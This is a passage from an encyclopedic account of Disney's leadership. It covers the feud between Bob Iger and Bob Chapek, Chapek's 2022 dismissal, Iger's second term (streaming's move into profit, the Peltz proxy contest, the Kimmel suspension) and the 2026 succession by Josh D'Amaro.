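Most of what is known about the next three years comes from people who took part in the quarrel. CNBC spoke to more than 25 people who had worked closely with the two men, none of whom agreed to be named. Iger declined to comment. Stewart and Barnes interviewed "scores" of people, some anonymously because they had signed confidentiality agreements, and reconstructed conversations only when several people confirmed the words. Their article contains much that plainly comes from Chapek, and according to its subtitle, Iger "undermined and outmaneuvered" him.

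Chapek's memoir, *Behind the Castle Walls*, appeared on 29 September 2026. *Former Disney CEO Bob Chapek Roasts Bob Iger in Book* (Taylor, 2026) quotes an excerpt in which Chapek accuses Iger of "a relentless three-year campaign to push me out". Where the book matches the Times article, the book should not count as independent confirmation, since Chapek is often the source for both.

Robbie Whelan's *The House of Mouse* (December 2026) is an unauthorised account, and Iger declined to be interviewed for it. According to *Unauthorized Iger Biography Calls Him Insecure & Vindictive* (Mike, 2026), an article on a Disney fan site, Whelan is harsh about Iger and harsher about Chapek, so the book is unlikely to favour either man. Iger has spoken about the affair only in interviews and at conferences. The A.V. Club's *Former Disney CEOs Bob Chapek and Bob Iger* (2026) likened his response to the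 memoir to an interview-length "subtweet", a complaint that avoids naming its target.

### Two bosses, 2020 and 2021

Iger began to have doubts about Chapek within two weeks. In March 2020 they flew to North Carolina for the annual shareholders' meeting, where Chapek was to take questions for the first time. Chapek went to the back of the plane to study a thick binder of notes. When Iger offered to brief him, he replied, "Isn't it all in here?" Both investigations report that this exchange made Iger think he had chosen badly.

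Accounts differ on whether Iger and Chapek had prepared together beforehand. CNBC reports that they had done so for an hour or two. Chapek told Stewart and Barnes that he had tried to prepare but Iger kept showing him photographs and the design of a new yacht. Some passengers also remembered this, while others said Chapek had gone straight to the back.

Disney closed its American parks days later. Chapek and McCarthy wanted to furlough more than 90,000 park employees at once, suspending their pay but keeping their health insurance. Iger overruled them, although he was supposed to be directing creative work and the decision had nothing to do with it. He wanted to wait until Congress passed a relief bill so that the workers would have some government money, and he may well have been right. Disney did not begin the furloughs until April.

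On 12 April Ben Smith, the media columnist of the New York Times, wrote that Iger had "smoothly reasserted control" and called Chapek the "nominal" chief executive. Iger had told Smith by email that a crisis of this size would naturally lead him to help. Chapek, furious, phoned Iger the next morning, and both men raised their voices. Arnold rebuked Iger for the column, and the board made Chapek a director three days after it appeared. In June the directors heard each man's complaints separately and told them to work together. According to CNBC, the board never made the two meet with a mediator.

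The most serious factual dispute concerns the months after that, when Chapek says Iger told him the directors had promised that Iger could fire him and return whenever he liked. Chapek immediately asked Arnold about it, and she replied that Iger might think so but that Chapek should let it go. Disney's spokesman told Stewart and Barnes that no such promise existed and that Iger would not have said it. Whatever was said, Chapek now believed that Iger wanted the job back.

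### The reorganisation

On 12 October 2020 Chapek announced the biggest change of his tenure. Until then, the heads of Disney's film and television studios had controlled their own budgets and had a large say in where their work appeared. Chapek left them to choose and make films and series, but made a new division, Disney Media and Entertainment Distribution, responsible for profit and loss and for deciding whether each title went to cinemas, television or Disney+.

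There were sensible reasons to separate production from distribution. Investors cared mostly about streaming, the pandemic had stopped production, and studio heads were holding back their best films for cinemas. Too many executives also had a say in what went on Disney+, and Mayer had told Chapek that the arrangement was messy. Netflix, Amazon and Apple divided the two functions in a similar way.

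At least a dozen senior executives told Chapek that creating the division was a bad idea. Actors and directors wanted to know before signing whether a film would reach cinemas, and studio heads could no longer promise that it would. Alan Bergman, the head of the film studio, refused to run the division. Chapek gave it to Kareem Daniel, a trusted colleague from consumer products with little experience of film or television.

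Iger disliked the reorganisation but would not say so openly. Chapek says he left a two-hour meeting at Iger's house believing Iger had approved it, and ten minutes later Bergman rang to say that Iger hated it and had told him it was off. When the board discussed the plan, Iger asked questions but did not oppose it. "This is his company to run," he told the directors. He told executives who complained to him that he disagreed with the plan but could do little about it.

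The problems of having two bosses became public in July 2021, when Disney released the Marvel film *Black Widow* in cinemas and on Disney+ on the same day. The pay of its star, Scarlett Johansson, depended on ticket sales, and her agent had given repeated warnings. Chapek considered a star's contract a creative matter and therefore Iger's responsibility, while Iger considered it an ordinary commercial dispute for Chapek to handle as chief executive.

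When Scarlett Johansson sued Disney, the company issued a statement accusing her of "callous disregard" for the effects of the pandemic. Iger and Chapek both approved the statement. CNBC reports that both disliked its tone but neither stopped it, because each thought the other was responsible. People in Hollywood mostly blamed Chapek.

Even so, the board was pleased with Chapek that summer. Disney's shares had been near a record, and at a meeting in Hawaii in June the directors kept Chapek for a private session while Iger waited outside. At his last board meeting, on 30 November, Iger warned the directors that the reorganisation had damaged Disney's creative businesses and that Chapek had divided the company, but he did not ask them to dismiss Chapek. Iger left on 31 December 2021, and Arnold became chairman.

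### Florida and the new contract

Chapek was now running Disney without Iger, and within weeks he was in trouble over a Florida bill to ban teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity in the early school years, which critics called the "Don't Say Gay" bill. Chapek wanted Disney to stay out of political questions, on which Iger had often taken public positions, and the board agreed on 1 February 2022.

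In early 2022, many employees were angry that Disney, one of Florida's largest employers, would not condemn a state bill restricting classroom teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity. On 24 February Iger tweeted that the bill would endanger young gay and transgender people, which made Chapek's silence more conspicuous. On 7 March Chapek sent staff a memo, approved by the board, arguing that corporate statements changed little. Two days later he reversed himself, telling the shareholders' meeting that Disney opposed the bill, and on 11 March he apologised to employees. By then he had also antagonised Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, and the state later moved to revoke Disney World's special tax status.

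Chapek could reasonably complain that the directors had backed the policy and then abandoned it. But he damaged his standing with Arnold, his main ally. She believed he had agreed to sign an open letter against such laws. When she learned during an emergency board meeting that he had not, he texted her, "I got busy and forgot to tell you."

That spring the directors seriously discussed replacing Chapek and asked Parker to step in temporarily, but he declined. By late March they had nevertheless agreed terms with Chapek for a new contract. In June, after Chapek fired the television chief, Peter Rice, Arnold publicly said that Chapek had the board's support, and Fortune (2022) reported that the rare comment had raised eyebrows. The board announced the contract on 28 June, calling him "the right leader at the right time". It was nominally for three years, to July 2025, but his old contract had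 eight months left, so the new one added little more than two years. According to CNBC, most directors thought he deserved more time. Stewart and Barnes say instead that Arnold was buying time and went ahead for lack of an alternative.

### The earnings call and the telephone call

Netflix announced in April 2022 that it had lost subscribers, and investors who had focused on subscriber numbers began to worry about how much money streaming was losing. By the time Disney announced Chapek's contract, its shares had fallen almost 50% from their March 2021 peak, and shares of other media companies had also fallen. Disney+ was still growing fast, which Chapek took as a sign that the business was healthy.

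In late September McCarthy showed the board forecasts for the quarter. Earnings would be 27 cents a share below what Wall Street expected, and streaming was on course to lose about $1.5 billion, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Chapek said she had blindsided him. His complaint is consistent with CNBC's account, in which McCarthy departed from what the two had rehearsed. But according to Stewart and Barnes, she had sent the directors the figures nine days earlier and Chapek had not read them.

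Worried executives spent much of an October retreat in Florida preparing for the results. Chapek took little or no part, and at one point petted a hippopotamus at Disney's Animal Kingdom. His spokeswoman says he attended every meeting he knew about. On 8 November he presented the results cheerfully, without mentioning the $1.5 billion loss, and the shares fell 13% over the next day.

Several executives then told directors they no longer supported Chapek. Besides McCarthy and Bergman, CNBC names Dana Walden, who had replaced Rice, and Josh D'Amaro, the head of the parks, who would succeed Iger. Walden and Bergman each walked with Iger on 12 November and described how bad things were. He told them to speak to the board. Walden asked whether he would come back, and he said he might, but that nobody would ask him.

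Arnold rang Iger at three o'clock on Friday 18 November. Iger confirmed that date to CNBC in February 2023, in an interview that Fortune (2023) summarised. CNBC later dated the call to 19 November, probably by mistake. Arnold apologised for their falling-out and asked him to return, and he accepted during the fifteen-minute call. They agreed on two years. Iger offered to work without pay, but the board later declined.

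The independent directors met on Sunday 20 November and voted unanimously to dismiss Chapek, two days after Arnold had offered his job to Iger. Arnold told Chapek by telephone that evening, and Disney announced Iger's return about four hours later.

### Why the handover failed

Iger picked Chapek as his successor, but by 2021 the two men were barely speaking, and by November 2022 Chapek had lost the support of his senior executives. Nobody disputes these events, but people still argue about what went wrong.

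Iger blames his own choice of successor. At a conference in 2023 he said that he had not vetted Chapek properly and had mistaken a good operating record for leadership. This explanation suits Iger, because it admits nothing worse than an error of judgment, but much evidence supports it. Chapek pressed on with a reorganisation that the people who had to run it did not want, and he went into a critical board meeting without reading the papers. He had hired or promoted some of the executives who turned on him, and they owed Iger nothing. But he did not cause the pandemic or the fall in media shares, and the parks recovered strongly under him.

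Chapek blames Iger for refusing to leave, and for 2020 and 2021 he has a strong case. Iger overruled Chapek on matters outside the creative field, let a journalist portray him as a figurehead, and told unhappy executives that he shared their opinion of the reorganisation. Chapek's claim that Iger spent three years plotting to replace him is much weaker. Iger had no formal power after December 2021, and Chapek made his worst mistakes after that. Iger did encourage Walden and Bergman to go to the board, but both told him they had already done so. Still, Chapek might have had more allies when he needed them if Iger had not second-guessed him for his first 22 months.

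The board had the best chance to prevent this. It appointed Chapek without interviewing him and left him with two bosses. In 2022 it renewed his contract after discussing his replacement, then dismissed him five months later with more than $20 million in severance. ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, called the handover a "failed succession". Iger was partly responsible for the board's weakness, since by 2019 he had personally selected all of its directors.

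Catz's suggestion in December 2019 that Chapek first become chief operating officer might have avoided most of the trouble. He could have spent two years learning about television and Hollywood, and the board could have passed him over without a public dismissal. But Iger would have remained chief executive, and he had removed the previous chief operating officer who was training to succeed him and stayed in the job himself.

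## The second term and the handover to Josh D'Amaro, 2022 to 2026

When Iger returned on 20 November 2022, Disney (2022) said he would serve for two years, set a strategy for renewed growth and help the board develop a successor. In February 2023 he told CNBC that he planned to keep to the two years. On 12 July 2023, the independent directors voted unanimously to extend his contract to 31 December 2026.

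Disney said the extension would provide continuity and give the board more time to plan the succession. Iger had put off his departure four times in his first term, so the news surprised few people. The board had a reasonable excuse, since Chapek's dismissal had left nobody ready for the job. The most likely internal candidates had each run only part of the company, and some had held their current posts for only a few months.

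### Undoing Chapek's structure

Iger began by undoing the reorganisation he had disliked in 2020. On his first full day back, he announced that Kareem Daniel was leaving and that Disney would break up Daniel's distribution division. He asked Dana Walden, Alan Bergman, Christine McCarthy and Jimmy Pitaro, the head of ESPN, to design a replacement.

On 8 February 2023, Disney announced that it would reorganize into three divisions. Walden and Bergman ran films, entertainment television and streaming together, Pitaro ran ESPN, and Josh D'Amaro kept the parks and consumer products. The people who made films and series could again decide where to release them, and they were responsible for the profit or loss. The new structure also let the board compare four executives who ran large businesses, and all four became candidates to succeed Iger.

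On the same day, Iger said Disney would cut 7,000 jobs, about 3% of its workforce, and save $5.5 billion a year. About $3 billion of the savings would come from non-sports programmes. He raised the target to $7.5 billion that November. Disney also removed dozens of little-watched titles from its streaming services and wrote down about $1.5 billion of programming in the summer of 2023, which angered some of the people who had made it.

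In *Disney's new D'Amaro-land*, an admiring opinion column in Fortune, Sonnenfeld and Henriques (2026) credit Iger with quickly repairing the damage Chapek had done to Disney's creative businesses. The box office took longer to recover. *The Marvels* and *Wish* both failed in late 2023, although Disney had commissioned them before Iger returned. Iger conceded that the company had made too much and that quality had suffered. In 2024 Disney had the two highest-grossing films in the world, Pixar's *Inside Out 2* and Marvel's *Deadpool & Wolverine*.

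He was less decisive about television. In July 2023 he said that ABC and Disney's other traditional channels might not be "core" to the company, which suggested he might sell them. He brought back Thomas Staggs and Kevin Mayer, whom he had once passed over as successors, to advise on ESPN's future. In the end Disney kept ABC and most of its American channels. It merged its Indian television business into a joint venture controlled by the conglomerate Reliance and kept a minority stake.

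### Streaming moves into profit

Disney's streaming losses peaked at $1.47 billion in the quarter that ended on 1 October 2022. According to Disney's quarterly results, the loss fell to $1.05 billion in the next quarter, then to $659 million, $512 million and $387 million. In the quarter to June 2024, Disney+, Hulu and ESPN+ together made their first profit, of $47 million.

| Financial year, ending around 30 September | Streaming operating result |
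|---|---|
| 2022 | loss of $4.0 billion |
| 2023 | loss of $2.5 billion |
| 2024 | profit of $0.1 billion |
| 2025 | profit of $1.3 billion |

The 2022 figure is not strictly comparable with the others because it includes ESPN+, which Disney later moved into its sports division. The difference is small compared with an improvement of more than $5 billion.

Much of the improvement came from raising prices. Disney+ without advertisements cost $7.99 a month in the United States when Iger returned and $18.99 by late 2025. Disney also sold a cheaper version with advertisements, spent less on programmes and restricted account sharing between households. It bought the rest of Hulu from Comcast for about $9 billion, in two payments, to combine Hulu with Disney+.

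Chapek deserves some of the credit. He had already arranged the first large price rise for Disney+ and the version with advertisements, both of which began less than three weeks after his dismissal. He had also promised that the service would become profitable in the 2024 financial year, and Iger met that deadline. But Iger was less willing to spend heavily in pursuit of subscribers, and without that change the business probably would not have reached a profit of $1.3 billion. Netflix, for comparison, made an operating profit of more than $10 billion in 2024.

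### The contest with Nelson Peltz

Peltz challenged Iger twice. His firm, Trian, asked for a seat on the board in January 2023. Disney refused, and Trian began a proxy contest, a campaign to persuade shareholders to elect its own candidate. Peltz called it off on 9 February, the day after Iger announced the job cuts and the new structure. By October Disney's shares had fallen below $80, and he started again.

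This time Trian represented about 33 million shares, nearly four-fifths of which belonged to Isaac Perlmutter, the former head of Marvel. It nominated Peltz and Jay Rasulo, Disney's former finance chief, to replace Maria Elena Lagomasino and Michael Froman on the board.

Trian accused the board of bungling the succession, paying executives too well for poor results and failing to supervise Iger. It also criticized the price Disney paid for Fox and the weak run of films, and wanted streaming to reach profit margins of 15 to 20% by 2027, similar to Netflix's. The charge about succession was the hardest to answer, because the board had mishandled Chapek's appointment and had since given Iger two more years.

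Disney replied that Peltz had no media experience and had offered no new strategy, and that Perlmutter was pursuing a personal grudge against Iger. Disney's criticism of Peltz was fair. Iger was already working on most of Trian's remedies, such as cutting costs and making streaming profitable. Peltz also hurt his case by asking, in a Financial Times interview, why Marvel needed films with all-female or all-Black casts.

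Disney gave shareholders other reasons to be patient. In February 2024 it announced a higher dividend, a plan to buy back $3 billion of its shares and a $1.5 billion investment in Epic Games, the maker of the video game *Fortnite*. A week before the vote it settled its lawsuit in state court over control of Disney World's special district, ending the worst of the fight with Florida that had begun under Chapek.

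Of the two main firms that advise shareholders, Glass Lewis backed all of Disney's directors, while ISS recommended Peltz but not Rasulo. At the annual meeting on 3 April 2024, shareholders re-elected the whole board. According to press reports, Iger received about 94% of the votes cast and Peltz about 31%. Disney's shares had risen by roughly half in six months, which Trian attributed to its own pressure and Disney to Iger's plan. Both probably contributed, and the rise made it much harder to argue for changing the board. Peltz reportedly sold his stake within two months for a profit of about $1 billion.

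### The strikes, Trump and Kimmel

Iger gave an interview to CNBC on 13 July 2023, the morning after the board extended his contract. Hollywood's writers had been on strike since May, and the actors were about to join them. Iger said the unions had a "level of expectation" that was "just not realistic". He was speaking from a conference for billionaires in Sun Valley, and his new contract could pay him about $31 million a year. Fran Drescher, the president of the actors' union, called the remarks repugnant and tone-deaf. Iger was more conciliatory in August, when he told investors that nothing mattered more to Disney than its relationships with creative people. He later joined the heads of three other studios in the talks that ended both strikes. The unions won some of their demands, including higher pay and limits on the use of artificial intelligence.

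In December 2024 ABC News settled a defamation suit brought by Donald Trump, then president-elect. Its presenter George Stephanopoulos had said on air that a jury had found Trump liable for rape, when the jury had found him liable for sexual abuse. ABC agreed to pay $15 million towards a presidential museum and $1 million in legal fees, and published a note of regret. Critics, including lawyers who defend the press, thought ABC had given up a case it could win. American law makes it very hard for public figures to win libel suits, and the judge in the sexual abuse case had written that what the jury found was rape in the ordinary sense of the word. But a federal judge in Florida had refused to dismiss Trump's suit, and ABC would have had to disclose internal messages and then go to trial before a Florida jury. ABC said only that it was pleased to have reached an agreement.

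The suspension of Jimmy Kimmel, the host of ABC's late-night comedy show, did more damage to Iger's reputation. On 15 September 2025 Kimmel said that Trump's supporters were trying to score political points from the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Two days later Brendan Carr, head of the federal agency that licenses television stations, suggested he might act against ABC's stations. Two companies that owned many of them said they would drop the programme. Iger and Walden took Kimmel off the air that evening.

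Hundreds of actors and writers signed a letter of protest, and some viewers cancelled their Disney+ subscriptions. Michael Eisner, whom Iger had replaced 20 years earlier, publicly asked, "Where has all the leadership gone?" Disney said it had suspended Kimmel to avoid inflaming a tense moment and that some of his remarks had been ill-timed and insensitive. It put him back on the air on 23 September, after less than a week, and in December ABC extended his contract to May 2027. The quick return is some evidence for Disney's explanation, but the company had suspended him within hours of a regulator's threat.

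In December 2025 Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in the AI company OpenAI and to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora, its video generator. OpenAI decided to close Sora the following March, and the deal ended before Disney had made the investment.

### What shareholders gained

Disney's shares closed at $91.80 on 18 November 2022, the last trading day before Iger's return. TheWrap's *Next Disney CEO Set*, an account of D'Amaro's appointment, gives a price that implies a close of about $104.50 on 2 February 2026. The shares therefore gained 14% in a little over three years, while the S&P 500 rose by about 75%.

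The result depends a good deal on the day chosen. Disney's shares fell by about 7% on 2 February, when it published quarterly results, and the gain measured to the previous trading day was a little over 22%. Disney trailed the index by a wide margin on any date near the end of the term. The index is a demanding comparison because a handful of very large technology companies produced much of its rise, but Disney also trailed Netflix, whose shares nearly tripled.

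*Today's Bob Iger's last day leading Disney* (Munis, 2026) put the company's market value at $176 billion on 18 March 2026, compared with about $167 billion just before Iger returned. He had stopped the losses in streaming but had not persuaded investors that Disney was worth much more, probably because profits from traditional television were shrinking at the same time. According to Sonnenfeld and Henriques, by early 2026 the parks and cruise ships earned 71% of operating income on 38% of revenue, which gave the head of the parks an obvious claim to the top job.

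### The second search

The board set up a succession committee in January 2023, and the search became more visible when James Gorman took charge of the committee in August 2024. Gorman had recently retired as chief executive of the bank Morgan Stanley and had joined Disney's board that February. In October 2024 Disney announced that Gorman would become chairman in January 2025 and that the board would name Iger's successor in early 2026, which it did.

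Gorman's main qualification was that he had just arranged his own succession at Morgan Stanley. He had prepared three candidates, and the two who lost stayed at the bank as co-presidents. Mary Barra, the chief executive of General Motors, who had won a similar contest herself, also sat on the committee. The other members were Jeremy Darroch and Calvin McDonald.

According to TheWrap, the committee met five times in the 2025 financial year and reported to the full board at each scheduled meeting. It set aside time to meet without Iger. The four internal candidates were D'Amaro, Walden, Bergman and Pitaro. Iger mentored them, outside coaches worked with them, and each spent time with all the directors.

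The board also considered outsiders. Gorman told Bloomberg that D'Amaro had beaten more than 100 other candidates, though probably far fewer were serious contenders. Disney did not name the outsiders, just as it had kept quiet about most of the outside candidates in 2005.

The directors voted unanimously for D'Amaro on 2 February 2026, and Disney (2026) announced the decision the next day. D'Amaro, then 54, had joined the company in 1998 at Disneyland and had later run that resort and Disney World. He had led the parks division since 2020.

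Walden, whom many had considered D'Amaro's main rival, became president and chief creative officer, a new post in which she oversees storytelling across the company and reports to him. Her contract runs to March 2030. Munis reports that her base salary is $3.75 million, 50% more than D'Amaro's $2.5 million, presumably to discourage her from leaving, though bonuses and shares make up most of what either can earn. Her appointment also addressed D'Amaro's most obvious weakness, his limited experience of Hollywood. McCarthy's objections to Chapek had included the same lack of experience.

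D'Amaro took over at the annual meeting on 18 March, more than nine months before Iger's contract ended. Iger had often stayed longer than planned, but Gorman told CNBC that this time Iger had decided the candidates were ready and that it was time to step aside.

| | Chapek, 2020 | D'Amaro, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Board's examination of the candidate | No interview for the job | Time with every director during the search |
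| Notice before the change | None | Six weeks |
| Seat on the board | Seven weeks after taking over | On taking over |
| Chairman | Iger, as executive chairman | Gorman, an independent director |
| Creative work | Directed by Iger | Directed by Walden, who reports to D'Amaro |
| Iger's remaining time at Disney | 22 months | Nine months, as adviser and director |

Sonnenfeld and Henriques consider the succession process a model of its kind. Richard Leblanc, a lawyer who advises boards, told Fortune that the arrangement was a "clean break," but his own reasoning suggests it was less clean. He argued that a new chief executive feels pressure to avoid sudden moves while the old one is still around, and Iger stayed until the end of the year on the board that supervised D'Amaro. However, Iger had no executive power, and Gorman chaired the board.

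Others worried less about the handover than about the problems D'Amaro would face. Michael Morris, an analyst at Guggenheim Securities, told TheWrap that these included the decline of traditional television, doubts about streaming profits and the need to earn a return on heavy spending at the parks. Disney had committed $60 billion over ten years to its parks and cruise ships, a decision D'Amaro had helped to make.

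### Iger in December 2026

Iger is a senior adviser and director of Disney until 31 December 2026. He attended his last board meeting in early December, according to Inquisitr's *Disney appoints former Walmart CEO Doug McMillon to board* (2026). On 3 December Disney announced that Doug McMillon, who ran Walmart from 2014 to January 2026, would join the board on 2 February 2027. Lagomasino, one of the two directors Peltz tried to unseat, will leave at the 2027 annual meeting under the board's term limits.

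For his next venture, Iger agreed in August 2026 to buy control of the Los Angeles Lakers basketball team with Josh Kushner, an investor. The seller, Mark Walter, had owned it for less than a year. The deal values the whole team at $12.5 billion, though headlines gave either that figure or $12 billion as the price. The two men are buying about 65% from Walter, according to an ESPN report carried in ABC7's *Jeanie out as Buss family sells last ownership stake in Lakers* (2026). At that valuation the stake would cost roughly $8 billion. A further 17.8% from the Buss family, the team's former owners, would bring the two men's share to about 83%.

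The purchase had not closed by early December. Jeanie Buss, who runs the team, had gone to court to stop her siblings from selling the family's shares. The hearing was set for 9 December (Hansford, 2026, *Court Date Moved To Dec. 9 After Jeanie Buss Files Continuance*). Shortly before that date, *Buss family expected to sell Lakers stake to Kushner, Iger* (Shelburne and Charania, 2026) reported that the family was expected to agree to the sale. The National Basketball Association still had to complete its part of the process. Kushner would be the controlling owner. In October, ABC News' *Bob Iger on his vision for Los Angeles Lakers, life after Disney* (2026) had called Iger a "new co-owner", although he said in the interview that his role was undecided.

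He has also written a second memoir, *One Last Time*, about his second term. It is due in March 2027 (Mike, 2026, *Bob Iger's New Book "One Last Time" Arrives March 2027*). When ABC News asked what he would change about his years at Disney, Iger said he "probably wouldn't want to do anything differently". He had been more self-critical in 2023 about his choice of Chapek.
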